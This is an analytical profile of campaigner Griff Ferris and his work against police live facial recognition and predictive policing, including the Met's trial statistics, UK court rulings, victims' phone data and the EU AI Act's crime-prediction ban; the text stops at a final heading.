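# Griff Ferris: Campaigner on Policing Technology at Big Brother Watch, Fair Trials and Statewatch

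## Legal training, employers and roles

Griff Ferris is a British campaigner and researcher who opposes police use of live facial recognition and of software meant to predict crime. He has a master's degree in law and has worked for three civil liberties organisations, first Big Brother Watch, then Fair Trials and, by June 2025, Statewatch. All three have issued press statements on policing technology in his name, which is the main reason journalists quote him on the subject. He has held staff posts and has not run any of these groups.

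Ferris's views are a little hard to separate from those of his employers. Campaign groups publish many of their longer documents unsigned, so he did not necessarily write a given Fair Trials report, even if he spoke for it at the launch. His signed articles and quoted statements are a safer guide to what he thinks. They also provide most of the dates in his career, because his profiles rarely include any.

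### The technologies he campaigns against

Live facial recognition cameras scan the faces of passers-by and immediately compare them with a watchlist of wanted people. The software maps each face by measuring the distances between its features, as The Canary, a British news site, explained during the early police trials. It then scores how similar the face is to those on the watchlist. If a score passes a set threshold, the system alerts an officer, who looks at the two images and decides whether to stop the person. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also triggers more alerts for innocent people.

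"Wanted" is used loosely here, because the watchlists in those trials could include missing people and "persons of interest" as well as suspects, according to The Canary. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police ran the trials, and the Metropolitan Police carried out ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019. Unlike an ordinary search of police photographs after a crime, the system measures the face of everyone who passes the camera, including people with no connection to any offence.

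Predictive policing uses data and statistical models to estimate where crime will happen or who will commit it. Critics, including Statewatch, often put "predictive" in quotation marks because they doubt that the systems predict anything. Some of the tools use machine learning and others are much simpler, so campaigners tend to speak of "automated decision-making systems" as well as AI. An automated decision-making system is any software that makes a decision or helps a person make one.

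Place-based prediction marks streets or areas as likely crime scenes. Statewatch's *New Technology, Old Injustice*, a report on Belgium, France, Germany and Spain, describes two kinds. Hotspot systems use police records of where and when past crimes happened to project future patterns, which officers see as a heat map. Commanders use the map to decide where to send patrols. Environmental systems are based on the assumption that the setting helps to determine where crime takes place. An algorithm gives each location a vulnerability value based on features such as street lighting, metro stations, fast-food outlets, public toilets and benches.

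Person-based prediction gives an individual a score or label for their risk of offending or becoming a victim. One British example is HART, a risk assessment tool that, according to Fair Trials, police used in deciding whether to prosecute people or let them onto a rehabilitation programme. Statewatch also includes tools for detecting allegedly false crime reports in this group. Unlike a hotspot label, which affects whoever is in the street, a personal score stays with someone and can bring police to their home or workplace. Similar tools can influence a judge's sentence or a prisoner's release date.

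Most of these systems use historical data, often from the police, and much of the dispute is about what such data measure. A police database holds the crimes that people reported or officers found. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will probably find and record more offences there, and officers guided by a model built on those records will be sent back. Statewatch argues that the systems reproduce existing bias in this way and lead to the over-policing of racialised groups, migrants and people in low-income areas.

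The argument is stronger against tools aimed at offences that police find by looking, such as drug possession, than against tools aimed at burglary, which victims mostly report themselves. It also does not settle whether a given heat map is more or less biased than the judgement of the officers who would otherwise plan the patrols.

### Education and early legal work

Ferris has an LLM, a postgraduate law degree, from the London School of Economics and Political Science. His profiles do not include the year. An LLM alone does not qualify someone to practise as a solicitor or barrister in England, and he has since worked as a policy officer and a researcher.

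Ferris worked as a litigation paralegal before he became a campaigner, according to *Griff Ferris*, an undated speaker profile from CogX, a London technology festival. Litigation paralegals work under the supervision of qualified lawyers, usually preparing documents and evidence for court cases.

He also took on employment and social security cases for the Free Representation Unit, a charity whose volunteers represent people at tribunals when they cannot afford a lawyer. At these tribunals, claimants contest the refusal of benefits and sacked workers bring cases against former employers. Legal aid seldom pays for a representative there, so the volunteer is often the only help a person has. The work is about as close to courtroom advocacy as someone can get without qualifying as a lawyer. Ferris also took cases for Lambeth Law Centre, which gave free legal advice to people in the south London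 borough.

CogX adds that he volunteered for Liberty and Reprieve. Liberty is a British organisation that defends civil liberties through campaigns and court cases. It now also works on police technology, and its *Predictive policing* demands independent testing of every AI system before police use it on the public, and a named person who answers for each decision that AI assists. Reprieve is a legal charity that helps people facing execution and prisoners held without trial in the name of counter-terrorism.

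Ferris has also volunteered as a legal observer at protests, and was still doing so when he worked at Fair Trials. Legal observers watch and write down what the police do, and tell protesters about their rights if officers stop or arrest them.

Much of Ferris's early work involved helping individuals contest what an authority had done to them. Such jobs are a fairly normal start for someone heading into civil liberties work in London, so they are weak evidence of an early interest in the subjects of the later campaigns. The order of these jobs is unclear.

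### Big Brother Watch

The earliest campaigning post in Ferris's public career was legal and policy officer at Big Brother Watch. Big Brother Watch (2019) described itself as a cross-party, non-profit organisation that works to "roll back the surveillance state" in the UK. Its methods include parliamentary lobbying, public-interest court cases and its own investigations. CogX described his job there as investigating and challenging the misuse of technology and information by the state, the police and private companies. It highlighted recent work on the legal challenge to police use of live facial recognition and on a campaign to protect the personal information of people who report sexual violence.

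It is uncertain when he started. The facial recognition case reached the High Court in July 2018, according to *Big Brother Watch and Baroness Jenny Jones begin landmark legal challenge* (2018), an announcement by the London law firm Leigh Day, but he could have joined the case after it began.

The Canary quoted Ferris, for Big Brother Watch, on the phone consent forms that police were asking complainants to sign. Big Brother Watch's *How a new “digital strip search” policy treats rape victims as suspects* (2019) records that police and prosecutors launched the policy behind the forms in April 2019, so the article must date from that spring or later.

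The firmest date is 6 August 2019, when Big Brother Watch, introducing him as "our Legal and Policy Officer", publicised an article in *The Times* he had written with Harriet Wistrich of the Centre for Women's Justice, a legal charity. In *Victims should not be subjected to digital strip searches*, Ferris and Wistrich (2019) objected to the police treating people who report sexual offences like suspects.

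He may well have stayed at Big Brother Watch into 2020. A photo caption in the group's *End digital strip searches* describes "Griff" handing in the campaign's petition, and the text beside it mentions two official reports due in 2020. But the photograph could be older than the text, so the last certain date is August 2019.

### Fair Trials

Ferris's next known employer was Fair Trials, where he was again legal and policy officer. The earliest evidence of him there is a statement in Fair Trials' *EU AI legislation threatens fight against discrimination and injustice*, which responded to the European Union's plans for a law on artificial intelligence. The article is undated, but the European Commission published its proposal in April 2021, so he had probably changed jobs by about then. He could have moved at any point in the roughly twenty months after the *Times* article.

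He had the same title when Fair Trials launched its report *Automating Injustice* and when Fair Trials and 114 other organisations issued a joint statement on the proposed EU AI Act. He later became senior legal and policy officer, but the date of that promotion is unclear.

Fair Trials (2021) described itself as an international organisation that campaigns for fair and equal criminal justice, and as the only one of its kind to work exclusively on the right to a fair trial. It does research, supports court cases that might change the law, and lobbies for reform. While Big Brother Watch deals with privacy and surveillance in one country, Fair Trials is concerned with what happens to people suspected or accused of crimes in any country. Ferris's public statements changed with the job, and the presumption of innocence, the right to be treated as innocent until proved guilty, became central to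 what he said about police software.

He led the organisation's work on AI and automated systems in criminal justice, including the campaign over the AI Act. He also worked on pre-trial detention, where accused people are held in custody before any court has found them guilty, and on remote justice, where defendants take part in hearings by video or telephone. His work also covered trial waiver systems, in which defendants give up a full trial, usually by pleading guilty in return for a lighter sentence. Plea bargaining is the best-known form.

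Fair Trials objected to risk predictions partly because authorities could use them to justify arrest and pre-trial detention, so someone working on detention would have encountered prediction software anyway.

As part of his job, Ferris ran a workshop at Goldsmiths, University of London, for third-year students on a module about AI, disruptive technologies and the law. Goldsmiths introduced him as a leading expert on AI and criminal justice. The students worked with reports from both of the employers he had had by then, *Automating Injustice* and a Big Brother Watch report on facial recognition. Goldsmiths gives no date for the workshop, but it took place after *Automating Injustice* came out, because the students used that report.

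Ferris talked about the spread of automated decisions and facial recognition in law enforcement, and their implications for privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. He then set the students a campaigning exercise in which they had to find practical solutions to the problems he had described. This was closer to training campaigners than to an ordinary law lecture. The choice of reading suggests that the college took campaign research seriously as teaching material, though a host's praise for a guest speaker is weak evidence of standing.

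### Statewatch and after

It is unclear when Ferris left Fair Trials. By 30 June 2025 he was a "Researcher at Statewatch", according to *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital 'prediction'* (2025), Statewatch's press release for *New Technology, Old Injustice*. Statewatch is based in London and has monitored civil liberties in Europe since 1991. It publishes research, policy analysis and investigative journalism, much of it for other campaigners to use. The new title suggests a move from lobbying towards research, although he was as blunt as before in his statement for the launch, where he said "These systems must be banned."

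No known source dates his arrival at Statewatch or gives a job title for him after June 2025. Statewatch's undated list, *Our staff and trustees*, does not include him. The list dates from early 2024 or later, because it includes a head of communications who joined then. Statewatch could have compiled it before he arrived or after he left. He might also have worked on a contract that kept him off the staff list, but that is a guess.

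The list shows how small this field is. One trustee, the Brussels lawyer Laure Baudrihaye-Gérard, joined Fair Trials in 2018 and became its legal director for Europe.

Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance* names Ferris as one of three consultants, unaffiliated to any organisation, who have supported a coalition of the same name. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, coordinates the coalition, which formed in June 2024 and wants a ban on predictive policing in the UK. The coalition's members include Big Brother Watch, Liberty and Statewatch.

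Open Rights Group does not say when Ferris was involved. He probably did this work before he joined Statewatch or after he left, since it would be odd to call him unaffiliated while he was on the staff of a member organisation. He may have worked for himself for part of 2024 or early 2025, before joining Statewatch, or he may be a consultant now.

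## Facial recognition and victims' phone data: Big Brother Watch

CogX highlighted two causes, live facial recognition and the personal data of people who report sexual violence. Much of Ferris's objection in both cases was that police were collecting sensitive data from people they did not suspect of anything.

### The argument against live facial recognition

In 2018, Big Brother Watch and Jenny Jones, a Green member of the House of Lords, asked the High Court for a judicial review of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition. In a judicial review, judges decide whether a public body has acted within the law. The crowdfunded claim was against the Home Secretary and the Met's commissioner, according to ITPro's *Privacy group issues legal challenge to facial recognition*. Jones had a personal reason to join. According to Leigh Day's *Legal challenge launched over "dangerously authoritarian"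 facial recognition cameras*, the Met had once kept a photograph of her on a "domestic extremism" watchlist while she sat on an official committee scrutinising the police.

Ferris worked on the challenge but was not a claimant. It is unclear how much of the legal argument was his or how the case ended. There had probably been no ruling by July 2019, when two academics studying the Met's trials were still discussing what a court might decide.

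Ferris was speaking for Big Brother Watch on facial recognition by 3 August 2018, when the group's *Facial recognition technology* (2018) publicised his interview for a Law Society podcast. The episode's introduction on Podbean includes an objection to "the lack of any legal basis or parliamentary scrutiny" and a warning that CCTV cameras could become identity checkpoints. Ferris presumably argued something similar in the interview, but the introduction's wording is not his.

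In a talkRADIO interview in May 2019, quoted in Big Brother Watch's *Police live facial recognition is a threat to freedom* (2019), Ferris called the technology an "authoritarian surveillance tool" and said that a permanent rollout would let police track people through Britain's CCTV network. He said accurate recognition would be "even more concerning", because it would treat everyone's face like a fingerprint. His objection, like his later call to ban crime prediction, did not depend on the error rate.

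The fingerprint comparison fits how the data is collected. Police normally need some ground for suspicion before they take a person's prints without consent, while a camera measures every face that passes. The comparison fits less well with what happens to the data afterwards. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on the Met's current policy, Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain that the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it does not match. Such a system does not track ordinary people around the city, but Ferris was warning about what police could do with the same software on a permanent camera network.

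### How both sides could quote true numbers

Much of the public argument was about accuracy. When the Met announced in January 2020 that it would start using the cameras operationally, it said only one person in 1,000 had generated a false alert in its trials. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, replied that the technology was "81% inaccurate". The two figures, both reported by Common Dreams (2020), are compatible because the Met divided the false alerts by the number of people who walked past, while Carlo divided them by the total number of alerts.

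Carlo's figure came from a University of Essex study, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). The researchers watched the last six of the Met's ten test deployments, beginning in Stratford in June 2018. They sat in the control rooms with the officers who handled alerts, attended briefings and debriefings, and read the force's legal documents. The Met gave them access but did not fund the work, and it chose not to reply to their draft.

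They counted 42 alerts that were fit for analysis. Officers looked at the pictures and dismissed 16 alerts as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people and lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

Eight of the 42 alerts were confirmed correct, or 19%, which is where "81% inaccurate" comes from. That slightly overstates what the researchers knew, because some of the four people who got away may have been on the watchlist. If all four were, the false share would be 71%. Police often cite the human check as the safeguard against bad matches. Assuming officers were right about the 16 alerts they dismissed, they still acted on 14 of the 30 known errors, or nearly half. Fussey and Murray noted a "presumption to intervene" among the officers who made these decisions.

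The two percentages are compatible, as an example with 34,000 passers-by shows (the crowd size is invented to keep the sums simple). At one false alert per 1,000 people, the system would wrongly flag 34 of them. If it also correctly flagged eight wanted people, it would produce 42 alerts, which is the real total. Then 81% of the alerts would be false, and 0.1% of the passers-by would have set off a false alert.

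If the same crowd contained ten times as many wanted people, the system would find 80 of them and still make about 34 mistakes. The false share of alerts would drop to 30% with the same software. Carlo's percentage therefore depends heavily on how rare wanted people are in a given street. The Met's percentage doesn't show how the number of false alerts grows as police scan more faces. Police scanned about 4.7 million faces in 2024, according to a figure from Liberty in Taipei Times (2025). At the trial's error rate, those scans would have produced about 4,700 false alerts. This is only an illustration, since an error rate from 2019 is weak evidence about current systems.

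The Met also said the system had identified 70% of the wanted people who passed it. This figure is harder to interpret because a police force cannot normally count the wanted people its cameras miss.

Big Brother Watch's *Written evidence (NTL0037)*, an unsigned submission to a parliamentary committee in 2021, describes how facial recognition misidentified a 14-year-old black boy in school uniform in Romford. Four plainclothes officers surrounded him, held his arms and checked his fingerprints, then let him go after ten minutes.

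### The case for the cameras

Fussey and Murray backed the complaint about the law. They found no explicit legal authority for the Met's use of the technology, and thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. They did not say that police should never use it or draw conclusions about its legality in general. Ferris went further by calling such scanning incompatible with human rights.

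In *RESPONSE TO THE UK GOVERNMENT'S CONSULTATION ON NEW LEGAL FRAMEWORK* (2026), Asress Gikay, who teaches AI law at Brunel University of London, argues against a ban or moratorium on facial recognition and names Big Brother Watch among those who want one. He points out that live facial recognition helped the Met arrest over 900 wanted people in a year. He says campaigners also once opposed CCTV, which most people now consider indispensable for solving crimes. He also thinks bans are self-defeating, because regulators need evidence from real deployments to design safeguards, including those against bias.

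The arrests are a real benefit, though it is hard to say how large. Responding to the Met's 2025 report on the technology, Big Brother Watch (2025) said police had scanned over 3 million people in London in a year. That is roughly one arrest for every 3,300 faces. Some of those arrested would have been caught anyway, but the number of arrests does not show how many.

Gikay's point about evidence is a fair objection to banning a technology early, but the Met's trials are a poor example of the learning he has in mind. Fussey and Murray found no clear plan for measuring whether the cameras helped the police, as opposed to whether the software worked. They also mention a Berlin test that used volunteers as the watchlist, which shows that researchers can study accuracy without stopping members of the public. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'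 with inadequate safeguards* summarises a related criticism by Yeung and Li, who re-examined the early trials. They argue that "trials" was a misleading word for operations that led to real arrests, and that a correct match does not guarantee a lawful or successful arrest.

Gikay wants the police to be constrained by legislation, an independent oversight body and outside authorisation for some deployments. A law like that would address the complaint in the podcast introduction, but not Ferris's. If the harm lies in measuring the faces of people nobody suspects, Parliament's approval doesn't remove it.

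### What the courts decided, and how far use has spread

The two most important court rulings on police use of facial recognition came in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a former Liberal Democrat councillor, not by Ferris. Bridges sued South Wales Police with Liberty's support. He lost in the High Court in September 2019, as Biometric Update reported, but won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. Saunders Law says he won because of shortcomings in the legal and policy framework behind the deployments. The appeal judges thought that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. This was a partial victory for campaigners, because a force could fix the problem by writing a tighter policy.

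The second case tested a policy of that kind. In February 2024 the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers near London Bridge doubted the match but still made Thompson prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Carlo sued that May, at least three years after Ferris had probably left Big Brother Watch. The Met published a new policy in September 2024, and the claimants amended their case to challenge it. That December, the Met agreed to pay Thompson a settlement over his original claim.

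The claimants lost on 21 April 2026. The judges ruled that the policy contained enough constraints to prevent abuse, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. Holgate and Farbey stress that the claimants accepted the Met's power to use live facial recognition and did not argue that its use was disproportionate. The claimants argued only that the policy let officers pick almost any busy part of London. The ruling is a serious defeat for Ferris's former employer, but it did not decide whether he was right in 2019 about human rights. Big Brother Watch has been raising money for an appeal.

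Police use of facial recognition has grown since the Met's trials, which involved ten deployments in about three years. British police carried out about 100 deployments between late January and late August 2025, Taipei Times reported. Big Brother Watch, citing police records, has said that police scanned over 7 million people in England and Wales in a year.

In May 2026 the Met used facial recognition cameras at an anti-immigration march in central London. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) called this the first use at a protest, although Big Brother Watch had told Parliament in 2021 of an earlier deployment at a peaceful demonstration. In June the Met announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho before Christmas, with six more areas of London to follow, according to Big Brother Watch's *Fixed facial recognition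 cameras to be installed in West End* (2026). These plans make Ferris's warning about permanent cameras much less speculative than it was in 2019.

The complaint about Parliament has also held up fairly well. PoliticsHome reported that no dedicated legislation governed police use of the technology, and that MPs had never debated that use in detail until the former culture secretary John Whittingdale tabled a debate. The Home Office has since consulted on a legal framework.

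### Phone data from people who report sexual violence

Ferris explained his reasoning on victims' phones more fully, in a February 2019 article for the Justice Gap, a legal news site. His employer republished it as *Why rape victims' privacy must be protected from intrusive investigations* (2019). Police were asking complainants for their phones and social media accounts, and often for medical, school and counselling records. Their software could not extract a single message, so it copied every message or every photograph, and sometimes the whole phone, which came to about 30,000 pages. Police could keep the material for up to 100 years.

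Investigators had a serious reason for wanting victims' phone data, because an innocent defendant may go to prison if police never see a message that helps the defence. A review of cases from January and February 2018 found that 47 prosecutions for rape and other sexual offences had collapsed amid claims that prosecutors had not given the defence evidence that helped the accused. Much of that evidence was digital. Russell, a legal academic at Bristol, thought the new consent forms were almost certainly a response. Max Hill, then the chief prosecutor for England and Wales, told the BBC that investigators would look at phones only where this was a "reasonable line of enquiry". The Canary quoted him as saying that only relevant material would go before a court.

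Ferris's main answer was that complainants had not validly consented. They signed under the threat that police would drop the case, and he argued that "coerced, ill-informed and non-specific" agreement is not consent in law. He gave three anonymous examples. Police dropped one woman's case because she would not hand over her phone, although the crimes she reported predated mobile phones. Another force gave a woman's abuser the entire contents of her phone, which she had handed in to provide one video. In the third case, police searched for material from three years before the reported rape.

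When critics accused the campaigners of wanting to keep text messages from the police altogether, Ferris replied that phone evidence can be "incredibly important in a trial". In *The Times* that August, he and Wistrich agreed with two defence lawyers that withholding relevant evidence would undermine a fair trial. They objected to "complete surveillance" of a complainant's digital life. The policy did not require police to say which line of inquiry they were pursuing, whose messages they wanted or from what dates.

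This argument is strong when police know what they are looking for. If a suspect says that friendly messages followed an alleged assault, officers can search by sender and rough date. The argument is weaker when nobody knows that a message that would help the defence exists. That situation worries defence lawyers most, and neither article explains how police should find such evidence.

Ferris also argued that the searches deterred victims and slowed cases down. In Big Brother Watch's *Rape victims being coerced into submitting mobile phone data* (2019), he said they were "swamping police in irrelevant information". Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that only 1.5% of rapes reported in England and Wales in the year to March 2019 led to a charge or summons, down from nearly 14% three years earlier. Many cases ended because victims declined to continue. It is hard to tell how much of this was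 due to phone searches, and the consent forms were introduced only after that year had ended.

In June 2020 Big Brother Watch published *Rape cases dropped over digital strip search refusals*, an investigation that does not credit Ferris. Police and prosecutors withdrew the consent forms that summer. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 then gave phone extraction a statutory basis. Police must now tell people in writing what information they want and why, and that refusing will not by itself end the investigation. These rules meet much of what Ferris and Wistrich had asked for, though Big Brother Watch had called the powers "seriously flawed" while the Bill was before Parliament. Many other groups had also campaigned for change, so Ferris's contribution is impossible to measure.

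The dispute over records held by others, such as schools and therapists, continued. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, called for an end to the excessive collection of victims' data. That September, in *Briefing on Intrusive demands for Third Party Material, Pre-trial Therapy Privilege* (2022), the Victims' Commissioner was still pressing the government over counselling records, which Ferris had written about three years earlier.

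## The campaign to ban crime prediction in the EU AI Act: Fair Trials

At Fair Trials, Ferris shifted his focus from police collection of data about people not under suspicion to software that helps police decide whom to suspect. He worked mainly on changing the EU AI Act. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed classifying predictive policing as "high risk", according to Computer Weekly's *NGO Fair Trials calls on EU to ban predictive policing systems* (2021). Police could have kept using such systems if the systems met standards on matters like data quality, and developers would largely have checked their own compliance. Ferris wanted the systems added to the Act's short list of banned practices instead.

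### The argument for a ban

Fair Trials' *Automating Injustice* (2021), published that September, sets out the full argument. The report names no author, but it lists Ferris first among three staff contacts, with Bruno Min and Misha Nayak-Oliver. He also presented the findings at the launch, according to Fair Trials' *Automating Injustice webinar* (2021). He may well have written a good part of the report.

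The argument for a ban begins with bias in police records. An early model in the National Data Analytics Solution, a project led by West Midlands Police in England, used the number of times police had stopped and searched a person as one sign that they would draw others into crime. In 2019/20, police in that area were four and a half times as likely to stop a Black person as a white person, and only 14% of stops led to an arrest. In a model like this, many searches that led to no arrest still count against the people searched.

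The predictions then create more records of the same kind. Police in Roermond, in the Netherlands, scored cars heading for a shopping centre to find pickpockets and shoplifters. A Romanian number plate added points. If the score was high enough, officers could stop the car and check everyone in it. Even when they found nothing, the car's details went into the police system, and that entry raised the car's score on its next visit.

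People with high scores may face surveillance, searches, questioning or detention, although nobody has accused them of a particular offence. Fair Trials argued that this undermines the presumption of innocence, because police treat people as criminals for things they have not done.

Ferris did not think regulation could fix this. "Putting safeguards or oversight in place is not sufficient", he said when Fair Trials called for the ban. *Automating Injustice* gives some reasons. If developers remove ethnicity from the data, postcodes and benefit records can stand in for it, and if they remove those too, the tool may stop working. Human reviewers tend to defer to software. Existing EU data protection law restricted only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an authority could avoid the restriction by keeping a person somewhere in the process.

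Bias is a reason for strict regulation, since it varies from tool to tool and better data might reduce it in some of them. The case for a ban rests on the presumption of innocence, an objection that would remain even if the predictions were fair and accurate. Ferris's objection to facial recognition also did not depend on the technology being biased or inaccurate.

The argument from the presumption of innocence also has the least support in existing law. Fair Trials conceded that the legal presumption generally takes effect only once the authorities charge someone, and that the European Court of Human Rights does not count preventive measures such as surveillance as criminal penalties. So the argument is mainly a moral one, and it needs some limits. A detective who watches a known burglar, for example, has not declared him guilty of the next burglary. The argument is also harder to apply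 to sentencing and parole tools, which Fair Trials wanted to ban as well, because the people they assess already have convictions. It is most persuasive where the consequences of a score begin to resemble punishment.

### Two Dutch systems

Dutch police have used ProKid since 2011 to assess the risk that children will commit violent or property crimes. The first version covered children under 12 and gave each child a colour, from white for no sign of risk, through yellow and orange, to red. The data included a child's contacts with the police, even as a victim or witness, and similar records for people at the same address. A child could therefore get a higher-risk colour because someone had attacked her mother. Police registered and monitored the children they had assessed, and referred them and their families to youth care and child protection services.

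An evaluation for the Dutch justice ministry examined 2,444 children whom ProKid had marked yellow, orange or red, and found that 902 of the assessments, or 37%, were wrong. Many of the mistakes came from registration errors or irrelevant incidents, so the figure is better evidence of careless record-keeping than of the limits of prediction. The objection to giving children a worse rating because they were victims would remain even if the police cleaned up their data, as a supporter of regulation could propose.

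Amsterdam's Top600, which began in 2012, is a list of people over 16 whom the authorities consider most likely to commit serious crimes such as robbery. Prosecutors ask for heavier sentences for people on it, and police follow them closely. In an account quoted by Fair Trials, police arrested a man called Jesse whenever they were looking for a street robber, and usually cleared him after a day. Arrests counted towards staying on the list, so he could not get off it. The list had 469 names in January 2020. That May, a Dutch broadcaster reported that more than a third of the young men on it were of Moroccan descent.

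The Top600 is a poor example of a system that targets people who have committed no offence. The city's criteria included repeated dealings with prosecutors and a sentence, so many of those listed probably had convictions. The figure on ethnicity also cannot show how much of the imbalance came from biased policing. If Jesse's story is accurate, it is more troubling, because being on the list led to the arrests that kept him there.

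Fair Trials overstated its case in places. It called the 62% accuracy of HART, the English tool used in prosecution decisions, "little better than a guess". HART sorts people into three risk groups, so a random guess would be right only about a third of the time.

### From the joint statement to the final deal

On 1 March 2022, Fair Trials and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, published an open letter asking the EU to ban predictions about places as well as people. Computer Weekly's *Ban predictive policing systems in EU AI Act, says civil society* put the number of organisations behind it at 38, while Fair Trials' *EU must ban predictive AI systems in policing and criminal justice* gave 49 besides the two organisers, although its list has 52 names in all. Big Brother Watch and Statewatch, Ferris's past and future employers, both signed. Two European lawyers'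 associations also signed, which probably made it harder to dismiss the ban as an activists' demand.

In his statement for the letter, Ferris said that trying to predict people's behaviour and punish them for it was "completely incompatible" with the right to be presumed innocent, and that only a prohibition would protect people.

In May 2023 two committees of the European Parliament voted to add a ban to the Act. Ferris called the vote "a landmark result" in Fair Trials' *EU Parliament votes for landmark ban on “discriminatory and unjust” predictive policing*. The full Parliament approved the same text in June, which he called "a historic result" in Fair Trials' *EU Parliament approves landmark AI law*.

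Parliament's broad text covered AI assessments that relied on profiling, personal characteristics or past criminal behaviour to estimate the risk that a person or group would offend. It did not require them to rely solely on these factors. It is less clear whether the text would have banned crime maps. A map built from burglary records arguably uses the past criminal behaviour of groups, which the text mentioned, but a map based on street lighting would probably have fallen outside the ban.

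Parliament then had to negotiate with the national governments, which pushed hard to weaken or remove many of the bans, according to Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems*. The deal they reached in December 2023 kept only a partial ban. Ferris said it was "disappointing" and "a small victory", and that the Act "ultimately panders to police, government and industry".

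### The case for keeping the tools

Governments and police forces had reasons to resist a ban. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, mention greater efficiency, especially for forces with few resources, and the chance to detect and deter crime earlier. Statewatch quotes Colonel Patrick Perrot, who coordinates AI for the French gendarmerie, as calling anticipation "a determining factor in the field of crime". In Britain, outside the EU, the policing minister Kit Malthouse preferred to let the courts test police algorithms because he thought new legislation could "stifle innovation", according to Computer Weekly.

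A better argument for the tools is that somebody has to make these judgements anyway. Judges guess at future risk when they decide whether to hold a defendant before trial, and they would still have to do so if the software were banned. HART was meant to help choose people for rehabilitation instead of prosecution, an aim that Fair Trials itself called "extremely positive".

In research on young offenders in Spain, machine-learning tools predicted reoffending more accurately than a structured assessment by professionals. But among people who did not reoffend, foreigners were almost twice as likely as Spaniards to be wrongly labelled high-risk by the tools. A government choosing such tools would need to explain why more accurate predictions overall made this disparity acceptable.

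The efficiency argument also depends on evidence that a given tool works. West Midlands Police admitted that it had no formal way to show whether its model for predicting serious violence would improve on existing methods. In early testing, the model's precision was 54%, so it would have been wrong about nearly half the people it flagged.

### What Article 5 bans

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based "solely" on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour. The traits can include nationality, debts, number of children or type of car. The ban covers both selling and using such systems, and has applied since 2 February 2025.

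The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably, because an assessment that also relies on something else may be legal. The European Commission's guidelines require any other element to be "real, substantial and meaningful", to stop police from avoiding the ban with a token addition. They suggest that established facts about a crime are most likely to qualify.

The ban also expressly exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". "Already" means that the facts have to come before the software's contribution. In the typical case, police have a reasonable suspicion about a particular person. Tools that qualify count as high-risk, so police must meet other requirements, including oversight by trained staff with the necessary authority.

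Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover place-based prediction, provided it does not profile individuals. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, but it does apply to systems supplied for both national security and ordinary policing. The guidelines do not define the boundary between the two, so governments could argue that systems used in terrorism cases are exempt.

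Three invented cases show how this works:

- **A score from personal traits.** A police force scores every resident of a town for the risk of committing burglary, using age, address, debts and type of car. This is banned. It should make no difference if a sergeant reviews the top 50 names, because the sergeant has no facts about a burglary either.
- **A score that also uses evidence.** A neighbour photographs a man climbing out of a burgled house. Detectives then use software to combine the photograph with his movements and criminal record, and to score how likely he is to have been involved. The exception applies, because they already had a verifiable fact linking him to the crime. The software is high-risk but legal.
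- **A map of predicted burglaries.** Software uses past burglaries to colour the streets where it expects more. The ban does not apply, even if people on those streets then face more police stops. If the software also scored named residents, that part could be illegal.

It is less clear whether the ban covers tools that score people mainly on their criminal records. A conviction is a verifiable fact, but it concerns an old crime, not the one the software predicts. Parliament's version mentioned past criminal behaviour and the final ban does not, so many tools that predict reoffending will probably stay legal, though a court could disagree.

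### Is the ban meaningless?

Ferris returned to the exception in *New Technology, Old Injustice*, the 2025 Statewatch report he wrote with Sofia Lyall. They argue that the exception "effectively renders the ban meaningless" because police can say, as they already do, that their software supports a human assessment.

This would be right if any human assessment were enough, but the wording also requires prior facts linking the person to a crime, which a force with only a risk score does not have. The European Commission's examples support this reading. It says the ban would normally cover a tax authority that identifies possible criminals by traits such as dual nationality and place of birth. It also considers a children's risk tool very like ProKid "likely" to be illegal, and a ban that covers ProKid has some value.

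Ferris and Lyall make a stronger case about what will happen in practice. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so the EU's Court of Justice may make the final decision. Police will usually be the first to judge whether their own facts are good enough, and the people they score may never find out that they were scored. Someone who does find out can complain to a national authority, but Statewatch points out that the Act does not oblige that authority to offer a remedy. About a year after the guidelines came out, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action under any of the Act's bans.

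The definition of AI may leave a bigger gap in the ban than the exception does. The ban applies only to AI systems, and Ferris and Lyall say that most police and criminal justice tools in Europe use classic statistical methods. If they are right, many of these tools may fall outside the Act. The Commission's example assumes that the software is AI, but ProKid is an actuarial tool, which adds up weighted risk factors. The ban therefore might not cover ProKid, even though it seems to describe it.

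"Meaningless" is too strong a reading of the law. The same report's more cautious claim, that many and possibly all of the systems it covers will escape the ban, is much easier to defend.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but did not change its rule on crime prediction. The amendments added two new bans to Article 5 and did not roll back anything already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). However, they delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as policing by 16 months, to December 2027. Tools that escape the ban will therefore go without most of their intended safeguards for longer, which strengthens Ferris's complaint a little.

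### How much credit Ferris can take

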